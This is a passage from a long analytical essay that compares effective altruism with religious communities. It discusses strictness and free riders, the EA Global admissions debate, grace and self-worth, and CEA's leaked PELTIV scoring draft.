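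Iannaccone's explanation starts from the fact that a congregation's members produce most of what it offers. Singing is better when others sing too, and a sick member gets more visits if the others are willing to visit. This makes it possible to free-ride, or enjoy what other people produce while contributing little. A minister can't measure members' devotion, but he can see whether they break a ban on coffee. A rule that devout people find tolerable and half-hearted people find absurd will drive the half-hearted away without anyone having to identify them. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes Iannaccone's follow-up paper of 1994, in which prospective members must "participate fully or not at all". The rule also changes how those who stay behave, since a member who may not go to the bar on Friday has that evening free for the church.

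A small example shows how a pointless burden can leave people better off. Suppose sixty members of a club contribute 10 each, forty contribute nothing, and every member receives a benefit equal to the average contribution, 6. The forty could get only 4 elsewhere, so they stay. The club then introduces a requirement that places a burden of 2 on each contributor and 7 on each non-contributor.

| | Before the demand | After the demand |
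|---|---|---|
| Committed member | 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Free rider, if all forty stay | 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| Free rider who leaves | 4 | 4 |
| Free rider who comes back alone | – | about 10 − 7 = 3 |

The forty free riders leave, because they get 4 outside and would get −1 if they stayed. The sixty committed members now receive an average of 10, minus the 2 they lose to the rule, which leaves each with 8 instead of the earlier 6. A free rider who came back would get only about 3, so none do. Although the rule itself produces nothing, it leaves the committed members better off by 120 in total and the free riders worse off by 80.

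Surveys of American churchgoers fit the theory reasonably well. *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (McBride, 2014) uses figures from 1987 to 1989, when members of stricter denominations gave their churches an average of $839 a year, or 3.4% of their income, and members of less strict ones gave $473, or 2.2%. Latter-day Saints gave 6.2% and Unitarian Universalists 0.8%. Members of stricter churches also rated their church slightly higher for meeting their spiritual needs. But the fit is loose. Jehovah's Witnesses, who are among the strictest, gave $304 a year, slightly less than the Unitarians, though they also spent many hours evangelizing door to door.

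These figures can't rule out a simpler explanation, that some people like sacrifice and join churches that offer it. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, therefore ran an experiment that didn't involve religion. They put people into groups of four and gave each person ten tokens. A token was worth one experimental dollar to a player who kept it, or 40 cents to every member of the group if the player gave it away. If all four gave everything, each would earn 16 dollars. But a player who kept all ten while the other three gave theirs would earn 22, so a selfish player gives nothing.

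In a second version of the game, each player chose a sacrifice of 5% to 45% of the value of the tokens they kept, and the experimenters grouped players who had made similar choices. Even at 45%, a lone free rider among three generous players would earn 17.50, more than the 16 they would earn by giving everything too. A purely selfish player should therefore choose the smallest sacrifice and still give nothing.

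In a later summary, Aimone and colleagues report that more than half of the players they classed as cooperators chose to sacrifice, while the others overwhelmingly refused. Players gave about 85% of their tokens in the costliest groups, 35% in the middle ones and 15% in the cheapest. Members of the costly groups could expect to gain overall but ran a greater risk of losing. If nobody gives anything at the 45% rate, each player goes home with 5.50, compared with 10 in an ordinary group.

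So the mechanism is real, and it works without a creed. The laboratory version was milder than most real ones, however, because the penalty fell only on tokens that a player kept, so someone who gave everything lost nothing. Moving to an expensive city for the cause, by contrast, costs even a devoted person money.

### The members a demand drives away

In practice, a demand weighs most on people with many other responsibilities. The example of the hundred members relied on a different assumption, that a demand weighs more on free riders than on committed people. A single graduate of twenty-three can move to Berkeley, take a job with a new charity and spend the weekend at a retreat without giving up much. A civil servant of forty-five with two children may care about the cause just as much, but she would have to give up a good deal to do the same.

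Suppose ten of the sixty committed members are like her, so the demand takes 7 from each of them too. Each would get 10 minus 7, or 3, by staying, which is less than the 4 available outside, so all ten leave. The remaining fifty won't notice from their own returns, because each still contributes 10, the average is still 10, and each still has 8. But the club's total contributions have fallen from 600 to 500.

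The ten were probably the group's best critics. Somebody who has worked in a ministry or a hospital knows how other institutions handle money and complaints, and her old friends will tell her when a plan sounds mad. She can also safely quarrel with the leadership, which a young employee who lives with her colleagues often can't. Choosing people who already share the group's values may narrow its thinking further, even if the group demands nothing of them.

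A more basic difficulty in applying Iannaccone's model to effective altruists is that strictness can make members happier without increasing what they contribute. In the original example, the sixty contributed 600 in total before the demand and 600 after it. The members were happier, but a malaria charity funded by their contributions would have received the same amount. A church may reasonably count its members' happiness as success, but CEA says it doesn't run its programmes for that purpose. An effective altruist who favours strictness therefore has to show that it makes the committed people do more, as it did in the laboratory, or do it better.

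### Communes, sacred and secular

Nineteenth-century American communes provided a harsher test of strictness. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler collected historical records on 83 of them for *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They counted how many of 22 kinds of burdensome requirement each commune imposed, including food taboos and limits on possessions, sex and contact with outsiders, and compared that count with how long the commune lasted.

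The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones. The religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, and the number of demands accounted for about 37% of the variation in their survival after the researchers allowed for factors such as size and founding date. Demands made no detectable difference to the survival of secular communes. Sosis's explanation was that constraints bind people best when people consider them sacred. A socialist who has to give up meat can ask what the rule is for, and has reason to resent it if the answer is poor.

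That result is awkward for anyone who wants effective altruism to be stricter, because the movement is largely secular and its members pride themselves on asking what things are for. A defender could reply that it resembles a religion closely enough to benefit from strictness, but most defenders have spent years denying the resemblance.

Survival is a crude measure anyway. A commune may last because its members are happy, or because they handed over their savings on arrival and can't afford to leave. Communes that last for other reasons may also accumulate rules over time. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival from 1995 onwards once they took other factors into account. The number of residents, the commune's age and whether it owned its land did matter.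 They tested religion, not strictness, so their findings don't refute Sosis and Bressler, but they do suggest that whether a group owns its land may deserve as much attention as what it believes.

Most effective altruists don't live in anything like a commune. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, points out that Iannaccone's model works well for groups that demand a great deal and much less well for groups that demand a moderate amount. Makowsky isn't hostile to the theory, since he also worked on the token experiment. Someone who gives away a tenth of her income and goes to a conference once a year belongs to a moderately demanding group, the kind the model handles least well.

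### Where committed members come from

Many devoted members of any movement first came for the company or the cheap food, whereas Iannaccone treats free riders as a fixed type of person. McBride argues that a church has to develop its contributors, and that it does so by letting people enjoy the place before they give anything back. If it turned away everyone who wasn't yet contributing, it would eventually run out of contributors.

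Even strict churches make room for people who contribute little. In 2014 nearly eight million Jehovah's Witnesses preached door to door, and a similar number of people attended meetings without preaching. Mormon bishops often send more visitors to members who contribute very little. These visits take up active members' time, so under the original theory they would be a mistake. McBride sees them as an investment in people who may contribute more later, and strict rules help to screen out those least likely to do so. The Amish and Hasidic Jews can be stricter still because they raise most of their recruits from birth.

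Effective altruists have to recruit adults, so CEA runs several kinds of event, including EA Global for people who already know what they are doing and EAGx, a larger series of regional conferences, for those who are newer. This division is sensible and close to what McBride would recommend. In 2022, however, EAGx turned people away too, and Nathan confirmed that the movement had no conference with open admission. One newcomer with a background in marketing applied to the EAGx in Berlin, and the organisers told him to try a conference nearer home. When he applied to EA Global in Washington, the organisers told him to try an EAGx. The next EAGx in his region was probably half a year away.

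### The case for open doors

Alexander thought that anyone who wanted to go to EA Global should be able to. About 1,500 people had attended the last one, compared with 10,000 at the American Psychiatric Association's latest conference and 13,000 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The movement could evidently have held a bigger event, but it kept EA Global small "as a design choice", and Alexander thought this choice was making it lose people it could not easily replace.

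He had been struck by a story about somebody who had volunteered at EA Global for several years. One year the organisers said they didn't need the help and that the volunteer wasn't impressive enough to attend. Then something went wrong and they begged the volunteer to come, and the volunteer took great pleasure in refusing. Nobody on Nathan's team remembered the case, though he thought it could easily have happened some years earlier.

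Alexander also doubted that anyone can spot promise. In his early twenties he was earning $20,000 a year teaching English for a Japanese company that soon went bankrupt. Kelsey Piper, who became a well-known journalist, was on leave from college and minding a friend's child in return for room and board. In 2020 the two gave a talk to a student group full of people with immaculate career plans, and he reflected that he and Piper would have been the least promising people in it.

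The comments weakened this example. One commenter recalled that Piper had been president of the effective altruism group at Stanford. A former member of the group had thought her obviously promising, even while she was on leave, and believed that the others had too. Piper agreed that her blog had made her promise obvious, even though she was a mess by conventional measures. So people who knew her work could judge her, but it is less clear that a stranger with a pile of applications could have. A member of CEA's staff admitted that EA Global had once rejected someone who was working at Open Philanthropy less than two years later.

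Alexander's best argument concerned people who never apply. He had stopped applying himself because he imagined taking a place from an eager student, then getting tired and going home early. When he mentioned this in a group of five, two others said they had done the same. Effective altruism teaches people to ask what would have happened without them, so some of its most conscientious members will probably decide not to apply.

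They didn't need to make this sacrifice. Nathan explained that there was no cap and that CEA admitted everybody who met a certain standard, so Alexander wouldn't have taken anyone's place. Other commenters then pointed to an acceptance email asking people who couldn't come to free up their spot, and to a page on CEA's website that listed limited space as the most common reason for rejection. Nathan had the wording changed. CEA has since said that it accepts the large majority of applicants and suspects that many people who would meet the standard never apply.

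Alexander also worried about ideas. At the 2017 conference he sat opposite a working-class recovering alcoholic who wanted to reduce the social pressure to drink. The man didn't persuade him that this was a better cause than bed nets, but Alexander thought about their conversation more than any other from that weekend. Admissions staff looking for people who fit their idea of promise will tend to miss people like this man, although he did get in.

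### What CEA and its allies replied

Many people who agreed that the process was flawed still wanted to keep it. One argued that every selection method produces mistakes, and that nobody thinks charities should therefore hand out jobs and grants without choosing. The same person doubted that an open conference would make anyone happier for long, because people would mind about jobs, grants and their status at the conference instead. This is probably true of some people, but a job rejection is easier to take if they still have somewhere to go with their friends.

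Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, made a different argument, based on culture. He told Alexander that admissions were one of the few ways left to steer the movement, and that he would probably stop attending an open event because the people there wouldn't share his culture. Alexander had used NeurIPS as a comparison, but Habryka saw it as an "unstoppable behemoth" racing towards human extinction and dearly wished it would try to be smaller. One reader replied that CEA had turned her down, then accepted her after she got an internship at an effective altruist organisation, though her culture had not obviously changed in between.

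CEA had some evidence on its side. When it asked attendees of the 2022 San Francisco conference about the event's size, 53% wanted it to stay the same, 34% wanted it bigger and 14% wanted it smaller. Nathan himself pointed out that these were people who had been admitted. The 2016 conference had been closer to open admission, and CEA remembered various drawbacks. But by 2022 it had a networking app and larger venues, and one attendee who had dreaded the bigger format was pleasantly surprised by how many useful people they found through the app.

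Alexander answered with numbers that he said were made up. If CEA rejects 1,000 people a year, 5% might be angry or discouraged enough to leave the movement. Another 5% might drift away for unrelated reasons when a good weekend at the conference would have kept them. He asked what the closed conference gained that was worth more than losing those 100 people. Nathan replied that CEA had looked into this and found that rejection did discourage people, but the effect was relatively small. He worried more about people who were put off applying at all.

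Neither of them published the data that would settle it. The individual stories are painful. One software developer, a self-described very devoted effective altruist, applied to EA Global twice while looking for work in the field. Both times, CEA rejected the developer and admitted the developer's partner, a beginner who wanted to go for fun. The developer changed plans as a result. A CEA staff member apologised and guessed that the applications had coincided with an experiment in favouring people who weren't yet very involved, which would have put the developer at a disadvantage.

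### What remains in dispute

Everyone in this argument accepts that a pandemic expert can't give half an hour each to 10,000 people. They disagree about whether the organisers need to limit admission to protect her time. Alexander suggested admitting everybody and restricting the networking app, or holding small selective conferences on particular subjects alongside a big open one. He couldn't see how extra guests would hurt a specialist in plant-based meat, who is already surrounded by AI researchers and journalists and must plan her meetings carefully. Nathan replied that many good conversations happen by accident, in a queue or over lunch, and that a two-tier app would hurt more feelings than it spared.

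Alexander seems right about planned meetings and Nathan about lunch. How much a bigger crowd would harm the conference therefore depends on how much of its value comes from chance encounters, and on who else would come if CEA stopped checking. Current applicants are a poor guide to who would come, because the bar has discouraged people who are timid or merely curious. Several commenters wanted CEA to try one open event and see what happened. An organiser of the Berlin conference pointed out that if 10,000 people came and a tenth of them went home upset, 1,000 people would be upset with effective altruism.

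A cheaper experiment would be to take the applicants CEA is least sure about, admit half of them by lottery, and check two years later what both groups are doing. This would replace Alexander's invented percentages with real ones for the people the admissions bar affects most, though it wouldn't show what a crowd of 10,000 is like. There is a precedent in Germany, where a community event adopted a lottery for any year in which it was oversubscribed, after a capacity limit had shut out a local member.

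No experiment would settle what members are entitled to expect. One commenter thought that people would accept an employer judging them purely on their usefulness, but that calling the enterprise a community leads them to hope for something else. CEA recognises the difficulty, and describes effective altruism as "both a community and a professional space". Another reader asked why, if CEA doesn't want the community to steer it, it runs the movement's main website and puts the whole movement's name on its conference. Renaming the conference would be easy, and Nathan said he was open to it. A new name would make rejection easier to take, but rejected applicants would still miss an event their friends were attending.

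## Grace: the case for regard that is not earned

A rejected applicant may mind missing the weekend less than the thought that her friends, who got in, now think less of her. CEA could make room for her by booking a bigger hall, but whether her friends still think well of her is a matter of grace, the unearned regard that Christians have argued about for two thousand years.

### Favour without merit

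Christianity Today's *Journey of Grace* (2014) gives "unmerited favor" as the classic short definition of grace. Lutherans and Roman Catholics argued over the details for almost five hundred years, but in 1999 both sides signed a declaration that God accepts people "not because of any merit on our part" (quoted in the Lutheran World Federation's *Accepted by God—Transformed by Christ*, 2008).

Unearned grace was an odd idea when it was new. The New Testament scholar John Barclay explained in an interview with Hill, *What's So Dangerous About Grace?*, that gifts in the ancient world went to people who were in some way worthy of them, as prizes do today. *Pure Grace?* (Barclay, 2013) gives the example of Philo, a Jewish philosopher of the apostle Paul's time, who thought that God gave lavishly but selectively. A gift wasn't a wage, because nobody had a claim to it, but a good benefactor still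 chose fitting recipients, since otherwise his gifts would upset the moral order.

Other Jewish writers disagreed with him. In 4 Ezra, Ezra begs an angel for mercy on the great mass of people who have done nothing good, and the angel answers that anyone would rather have a scrap of gold than a heap of dust. Paul's view was close to Ezra's. On Barclay's reading, he went through the patriarchs and refused to find any quality in them that explained why God had chosen them.

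Barclay also distinguishes "unconditioned" gifts from "unconditional" ones in the conclusion to his later book, which Patheos reprints. The recipient of an unconditioned gift needs no qualifications, but the giver may still hope for a response, so the gift need not be unconditional. Paul expected a great deal from his converts. Grace in this sense is compatible with very high standards, so it might suit effective altruists, who have them.

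Dominic Roser, a Christian effective altruist, thinks grace would suit effective altruists well. People who admit how far they fall short usually end up miserable, and in *Demandingness, Grace, and Excited Altruism* Roser argues that grace breaks this link, so that a Christian can be wholly guilty and wholly well at once. He adds that most secular moral thinking offers little help in coming to terms with failure. That seems a fair complaint about any theory on which almost everybody fails. But in *Control or surrender* Roser writes that effective altruism encourages people to take control, whereas Christianity asks them to let go. Part of the comfort of grace comes from believing that God is in charge, so an atheist who admires the idea still can't get that part of the comfort.

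### The arithmetic of one's own life

In *Can my self-worth compare to my instrumental value?* (2020), Cecilia Tilli described losing this comfort. She grew up close to her local church, stopped believing in her teens and later worked for EA Sweden. Church and movement seemed alike to her in many ways, since both gave her a purpose, supportive friends and the feeling that she might even be some kind of heroine. But the church had also kept reminding her that God loved her just as she was, which had cushioned the demands of the mission. She could find nothing in effective altruism to replace that reassurance, and the movement's way of counting value seemed to imply the opposite.

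Effective altruists often count benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Suppose a woman of thirty can expect fifty more healthy years. She gives £4,000 a year to a malaria charity for 35 years, the charity saves one child for every £4,000, and each child then lives fifty healthy years. The last row of the table shows the result if she gives ten times as much.

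| Her yearly donation | Her own healthy years | Healthy years she gives others | Her own share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| £4,000 | 50 | 1,750 | 2.8% |
| £40,000 | 50 | 17,500 | 0.3% |

Tilli concluded that her value seemed to be mostly instrumental, because the more good she did, the smaller her own life looked beside it. She wondered whether she could justify looking after herself except as a way to perform better. The £400 spent on a weekend away is a tenth of the cost of saving a child's life, or the equivalent of five healthy years. She feared that people who thought like this would burn out, and that those with the most potential would be especially vulnerable because the gap between the good they could do and the value of their own lives was widest.

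She suspected that effective altruism might have more than its share of people who tie their self-worth to their performance, but she didn't think it had caused the problem, since plenty of people elsewhere do the same. *Less often discussed EA emotional patterns* quotes one member who regarded donating regularly as, in a way, a justification for staying alive, and another who thought the movement was very compelling for people who have trouble believing that their lives have intrinsic worth. A few remarks can't show how common this is, but the first is alarming, because someone who reasons like that could lose their reason to live if they lost their income.

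One reader asked whether successful missionaries had the same trouble. Moses, for example, rescued a whole people and would presumably have had it badly. Tilli replied that she had never felt that anything could make being created and loved by God seem less important. In church, then, she had never measured her worth on the same scale as her usefulness, but the QALY table has only one scale for both.

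### Does her happiness count?

In the longest reply, Will Bradshaw pointed out that whatever makes other people's lives valuable also makes hers valuable. On a consequentialist view, which judges actions by their results, her happiness is good in itself, so however much good she does, it is better if she is also happy.

He was right, though the table makes this easy to miss. She and each of the 35 children can expect fifty more healthy years, so the arithmetic doesn't rank her below any of them. Any one of the children would look just as small beside the other 34. A donor who pays for bed nets is useful only because the people they protect have intrinsic value, and it would be strange to hold that everyone has such value except the donor.

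But this only makes her wellbeing count equally with other people's, which isn't the comfort she had asked for. Her pleasure in the weekend counts, but as two good days against five years of somebody else's life. Other readers argued, correctly, that people are usually best placed to look after themselves, because they know their own needs and can only guess at a stranger's. But she would have to be about nine hundred times better at helping herself to make up the difference between two days and five years. Bradshaw admitted that the good she could do for others might outweigh her own wellbeing, and called this the fundamental demandingness of consequentialist morality.

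He also defended instrumental value. He cares a great deal about democracy and civil liberties, though he values them only for what they bring about. He thought it was a tragic error for people to treat their own instrumental value as a "half-real consolation prize". The comparison doesn't quite work, because a person, unlike a democracy, can mind being a means to an end.

### Rest as an investment

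A more popular reply is that self-regard helps people do more good. Bradshaw found that guilt made him timid and less kind, so he did just enough to avoid feeling bad and stopped trying to do anything bigger. Another reader thought that people who place substantial intrinsic value on themselves have a larger social impact in the long run. *Why Many EAs Probably Undervalue Their Happiness* makes a similar argument but concedes that the money for a vegan ice cream could have gone to the Against Malaria Foundation and that many successful people are unhappy.

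The woman considering the £400 weekend can calculate whether to go. Suppose burning out would stop her donations for two years, and those donations would have saved two children's lives, or 100 healthy years. If the weekend cuts her chance of burning out by ten percentage points, it saves an expected ten healthy years, more than the five that donating the £400 would save, so she should go. If it cuts the chance by only four points, it saves four years, and she should stay at home. Her right to a weekend off then depends on an estimate that nobody can make to within six percentage points.

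One of Tilli's readers objected that this was "still an instrumental reason" to value oneself, though Tilli had complained that effective altruists justify all self-concern by the greater good. The same reader doubted the evidence. Successful people may have high self-regard, but so do many people who fail, and some of the worst failures are self-assured people who succeed with the wrong values. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of American missiles to be false, didn't seem to think much of himself. Someone who reread the discussion during Bankman-Fried's trial found it sad.

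Surprisingly, Tilli said her concerns were mostly practical, and that she wouldn't care much about self-worth if it didn't seem to matter for mental health. Even her complaint about being treated as a means was based partly on results.

People who rest for the sake of the cause often find that it doesn't work. In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends*, Tyler Alterman describes going back to films and poetry because he needed them to keep going, while something in the back of his head urged "Refresh me faster!" Ronja, in *All of Ronja's Comments + Replies*, calls this the "trick" flavour, which comes from pretending to do things for their own sake while the optimising part of the mind is still in control. She got past it only by showing the optimising part that it had failed by its own standard, because its methods had left her depressed and unable to do anything.

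Her case suggests that the instrumental argument has a limited use. A man may join a choir because his doctor tells him to get out more, and still be singing there ten years later because he likes it. Similarly, a calculation can lead an exhausted person to stop calculating for a while, but she is still calculating if she checks every Sunday evening whether the weekend was worth it.

### How Tilli stopped worrying

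More than a year after writing her essay, Tilli reread it and found she felt quite differently. She had not worked out how to weigh self-worth against usefulness, but the issue had "just kind of faded away". She thought this might be because she had made close friends among other highly engaged effective altruists. They supported her work, but they also joked with her, asked about her private life and seemed to like her as a person.

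This made her doubt her account of the church as well. Perhaps she had been comforted more by a congregation that loved and supported her than by the doctrine that God found her perfect. She thought this was good news, because people can love and support each other without a religion. She wondered whether effective altruists should be careful about over-optimising their meetings, and it is indeed hard to find out whether somebody likes you in a half-hour conference slot with an agenda.

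One person's recollection is weak evidence, and she has not answered the arithmetic. But if the arithmetic had been the main cause of her distress, she would probably have needed an answer to it before she felt better. In a later comment she said that she now values herself and the people she loves far more than they would "deserve" from a detached point of view. She had no justification for this and had stopped looking for one.

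### Living with falling short

In *Imperfection is OK*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2024) defends that attitude. He tells his students that he sometimes eats meat and doesn't really think it justifiable. He thinks many moral philosophers invent theories to justify their faults, and he would rather his students hear a teacher admit one. People who can bear to be imperfect have less need to fool themselves about what would be better. This may be the best practical argument for grace in a movement that depends on members admitting mistakes.

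An AI-alignment researcher replied that the essay wasn't for people in his position, because meeting any standard lower than saving the world would leave the world unsaved. Chappell answered that he was all for aiming high and was saying only that people needn't feel bad about themselves when they missed. The researcher was choosing a target, and being kind to himself wouldn't make an inadequate plan adequate. But Chappell was asking how the researcher should regard himself if the plan fails, and the difficulty of alignment has no bearing on that.

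But Chappell's own offer depends on meeting a standard, which is low but still possible to fail. He thinks people should feel good about their existence once they can expect to do more good than harm, and he suspects that many people fall short because they eat a typical American diet. They can meet the standard by going vegan or by giving a couple of hundred dollars a year to animal charities.

The alternative is to ask less of people. *In defence of moral laxity* (2024), which criticises Chappell's earlier writing, defends supererogatory acts, or good deeds beyond what duty requires. If duty has a limit, people can reach it and say they have done enough. Many would find this easier to live with than an endless demand and forgiveness for not meeting it. The danger is that they will set the limit at whatever they already do. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) thinks most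 people aim to be about as good as their peers, which he considers a somewhat bad way to live, though not a terrible one.

*All the Lives You Can Change* (2026), an introduction to effective altruism for Christians by Roser, David Zhang and J. D. Bauman, describes this lowering of standards as the usual secular response to failure. They answer instead that "our impact and our worth are utterly independent from each other". They write that God finds Norman Borlaug, whose work on crops fed billions, no more fascinating or worthy of love than somebody in a small town with an addiction and a stalled career.

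In *Christians and effective altruism*, a review of the book, Brennan (2026) agreed about the problem but couldn't accept the solution. Ambitious people who reach their goals set harder ones, so each of them eventually reaches something they can't do, whether that is winning the presidency or getting out of bed. The movement's talk of heroism then offers them only advice to get better. Brennan, an atheist, found a partial substitute in the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea of wonder at animals. If an octopus deserves awe without doing anything to earn it, a person struggling to keep the 10% pledge might deserve some too. But Brennan refused to settle for being merely decent, and had no good answer to how an atheist can keep such high ideals and bear to fall so far below them.

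*In praise of unhistoric heroism* (rosehadshar, 2020) calls the life of Dorothea Brooke, the heroine of George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, a triumph. Dorothea dreams of relieving rural poverty and achieves none of her schemes, but she makes life better for the people around her. Another effective altruist had called her life a tragic failure. rosehadshar, herself an effective altruist, thought members of the movement should expect their own lives to resemble Dorothea's. She had heard several of them lament that they would never have more than a sliver of the impact of Carl Shulman, a researcher whom many in the movement admire. She replied that "being Carl Shulman isn't the game". She admired a friend who said he would happily sweep the floors at the Centre for Effective Altruism if that were the most useful thing he could do.

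One commenter worried that this would lead people to underrate what they can achieve. At the then-current estimate of about £2,500 per life saved, someone on an ordinary graduate salary who gave 10% could save dozens of people, and a high earner could save hundreds. By comparison, Oskar Schindler is famous for saving 1,200. The commenter would expect such donors to get a more enthusiastic funeral speech than Dorothea did.

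Rosehadshar wrote that what matters about her as a person is the greatness of her heart, not of her deeds. This is a gentler test than lives saved, and probably a fairer one, but a tired and resentful person can fail it. Someone too depressed to pursue anything with a constant heart would need regard that depends on neither heart nor deeds.

### Promises of love

Another effective altruist asked members of the EA Forum to give one another this kind of regard out loud. Before important job applications, friends and family had told the writer, "Whether you succeed or not, I love you", which saved many hours of self-doubt. In the movement, the writer had heard people revise their opinion of somebody's innate talent because of how one internship went. An early failure is weak evidence about a career, and people who are afraid of being written off think badly and avoid risks. The writer's closest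 friends in the movement could say that a piece of work should have been better and then help to improve it. The writer assumed these friends' regard was conditional on "not being an asshole", and thought that reasonable.

A reader replied that people judge one another all the time, and that pretending otherwise had once brought him brief relief and then sorrow. He said that successful people get more grants, jobs and romance, and a "worth" that affects none of these seemed rather empty to him. A commenter on Tilli's essay had raised a similar doubt, suspecting that "I'm inherently valuable" may be neither true nor false, in which case a person who says it is only comforting herself.

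The charge that unearned worth is an empty idea is only partly right. The idea doesn't help predict who will get a grant, but believing it affects how people treat someone whose grant falls through, such as whether they call, invite them to dinner as usual or tell others about the failure. People notice when calls, invitations or hugs stop, even though such gestures can't be true or false. If none of this changes after a failure, the regard was real, whatever philosophers decide about the claim that worth is unearned.

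The critic's other, more serious objection was that real psychological safety is better than none, but a veneer of it is far worse than none. He had been in groups that appeared to accept everyone but didn't when pushed a little. People who are told they will be loved whatever happens may take risks or confess mistakes that they otherwise wouldn't, and if the promise is false, they are worse off than if nobody had made it. He also pointed out that people can care unconditionally for only so many others. A movement of thousands therefore can't promise love, though four friends can. Another reader guessed that such discussions had never resonated with him because he had a happy marriage and a good relationship with his parents.

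### Regard and access

If every applicant has the same unearned worth, that worth can't help a funder choose among them. A funder who backs a weak malaria project out of kindness to the applicant is giving away money meant for children with malaria. For grants, Philo's discriminating benefactor is a better model than Paul's God. Grace applies to how a funder turns applicants down. The funder can give the true reason, avoid sharing a low opinion of them at parties, and read next year's application as if it came from someone who might have improved.

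The distinction between regard and access matters most when a person has done harm. Suppose the organiser of a local group has pestered three newcomers for sex, and the group removes him. A friend may still have dinner with him, tell him plainly that he behaved badly and help him find a therapist. These are forms of regard that he hasn't earned, and the friend chooses to take on any burden they bring. Giving him back his keys and his list of new members would restore his access, and would put other newcomers at risk without their consent.

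People who value forgiveness are prone to confuse forgiving a man with letting him back in. An organiser who wants to be merciful may feel he must prove it by readmitting him, and a woman who objects can then be accused of lacking charity. Churches have long preached grace, and the Christian writer Nils von Kalm calls their child sex abuse scandals the ultimate betrayal. Barclay's distinction helps here, because a gift that needs no qualifications may still come with expectations, and one of them can be that the man stays away from newcomers.

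Even then, regard for the man means that the group owes him a fair hearing and an accurate account of what he did, without embellishment. It can also hope that he does well elsewhere. He may not experience this as grace, particularly if his job, his room and all his friends came through the group.

### Can either last without the other?

A group can include everyone for a long time without extending grace to anyone, as many sales teams do. Members know their rankings, the successful ones enjoy them, and replacements keep arriving. This may be a stable way to run a business, but it makes the group a hopeless place to admit that a research project has failed, because everyone has a reason to hide bad news. Including more people doesn't fix this, because they are ranked too.

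Grace without inclusion can last between two people who have some other reason to meet, like the seminar organiser and the old friend he turned down. It is much harder to keep up when people have to be selected for every occasion where they might meet. If a woman's friends work at an organisation that didn't hire her, live in a house whose residents chose somebody else and spend their weekends at conferences that rejected her, they may think as warmly of her as ever but not see her, and after a year or two their regard will be of little use to her, though still sincere.

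Churches are selective about whom they appoint but welcome anyone to Sunday services. A bishop can refuse to ordain a man, and his parish will still expect him at the service that week. Local effective altruism groups that take anyone who turns up offer something similar, as long as the organisers don't use meetings to screen people for jobs.

Tilli's friends were also highly engaged in effective altruism, and it is unclear from her comments whether the friendships would have lasted if she had left. One of her readers loved that the movement "isn't about me/us". He thought it was a good place to meet like-minded friends but shouldn't be anybody's home or crutch. He also thought a community would be less robust if its members made it their everything. This is probably sound advice for a newcomer. She can follow it by keeping up with a sister or a few old friends outside the movement, without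 waiting for the movement to change.

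## How people are scored, admitted and hired

In 2020, Tilli feared that effective altruism valued her mostly as a means to other people's welfare. In 2019, someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had drafted a system for valuing people that way and tested it on the names of real people.

### The PELTIV draft

The unit was the PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who knew many effective altruists and had become one of their sharper critics, received a leaked copy of the draft in 2019 and described it in Vox in 2023. By her account, some of CEA's leaders were testing the measure. Staff were to score conference attendees, keep the scores in a "database for tracking leads", and share with 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation, a list of those likely to become highly dedicated. One table covered potential donors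 and another potential workers for the cause.

Any employer would want to know about some of the qualities, such as integrity, conscientiousness and strategic judgement. The list also included IQ and being "value-aligned", which means sharing the movement's goals and ways of reasoning. Someone had weighted these qualities under the heading "crappy uncalibrated talent table". A candidate with an average IQ of 100 would lose points, and only people above 120, about one person in eleven, could gain points for IQ. Applicants who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations scored highest.

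The draft equated 13 points with 1,000 "pledge equivalents" and with three million "aligned dollars". A pledge equivalent was probably one person promising a tenth of their income. If so, a single point was worth about 77 such people, or $231,000, and the 10,000 or so people who had taken the pledge by the end of 2025 would together be worth ten people with 13 points each. The rate also valued each pledger at $3,000, which is less than a pledger with a salary of $40,000 gives in one year.

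Cremer confronted the person behind the measure, who told her that it had been dropped. She asked for a public apology, and he agreed that the community should hear about the experiment. She says the community didn't hear about it until she wrote about it herself.

Some effective altruists were unimpressed by the scandal. One pointed out that charities routinely keep databases of supporters. Greenpeace may record a teenager who signs a petition as a student with low earnings who could give later, and phone her every year until she does. If she looks rich, it will research her more thoroughly. This is a fair defence of the donor table. It is a much weaker defence of the other table, because Greenpeace doesn't usually guess its supporters' IQs, and the teenager isn't hoping to find her career and most of her friends through Greenpeace.

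Another reader asked how people would feel if a CEA employee chatted with them briefly and wrote down "IQ 100", and they lost opportunities as a result. Someone replied that they would be happy, because they were in effective altruism to give opportunities rather than get them. That attitude is admirable, but a policy can't assume everyone shares it. The same person thought measuring IQ was a stupid idea and that anyone who insisted on it should at least use a test.

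The low scores for poverty and climate work caused more anger than the IQ column and are harder to dismiss as a silly mistake. A defender correctly noted that they were meant to capture a person's value to the cause, not intelligence. The difficulty is that anyone who thinks AI threatens everybody's life, and that few people are working on it, will conclude that one more AI researcher does more good than one more malaria researcher. That conclusion follows from the ranking of causes, even without a spreadsheet. But a spreadsheet makes it tempting to use the scores for other purposes, such as deciding whom to have lunch with.

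The draft is good evidence of what some senior people thought worth measuring in 2019, but poor evidence of whom CEA has admitted since. Cremer believes that labels such as "highly engaged EA" have replaced PELTIV. If so, that is an improvement, because engagement is at least judged by what a person has done, whereas the IQ figure would have been a stranger's impression.

### Who gets into EA Global

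CEA has published approval rates for EA Global. The last column of the table gives a rough number of people turned down, calculated from those rates.

| Year | Conferences | Applicants | Approved | Turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bay Area, London | 1,414 | 68% | 460 |
| 2021 | London | 1,768 | 92% | 140 |
| 2022 | San Francisco, London, Washington | 5,988 | 76% | 1,440 |
| 2023 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 4,036 | 76% | 960 |
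| 2024 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 3,460 | 84% | 540 |

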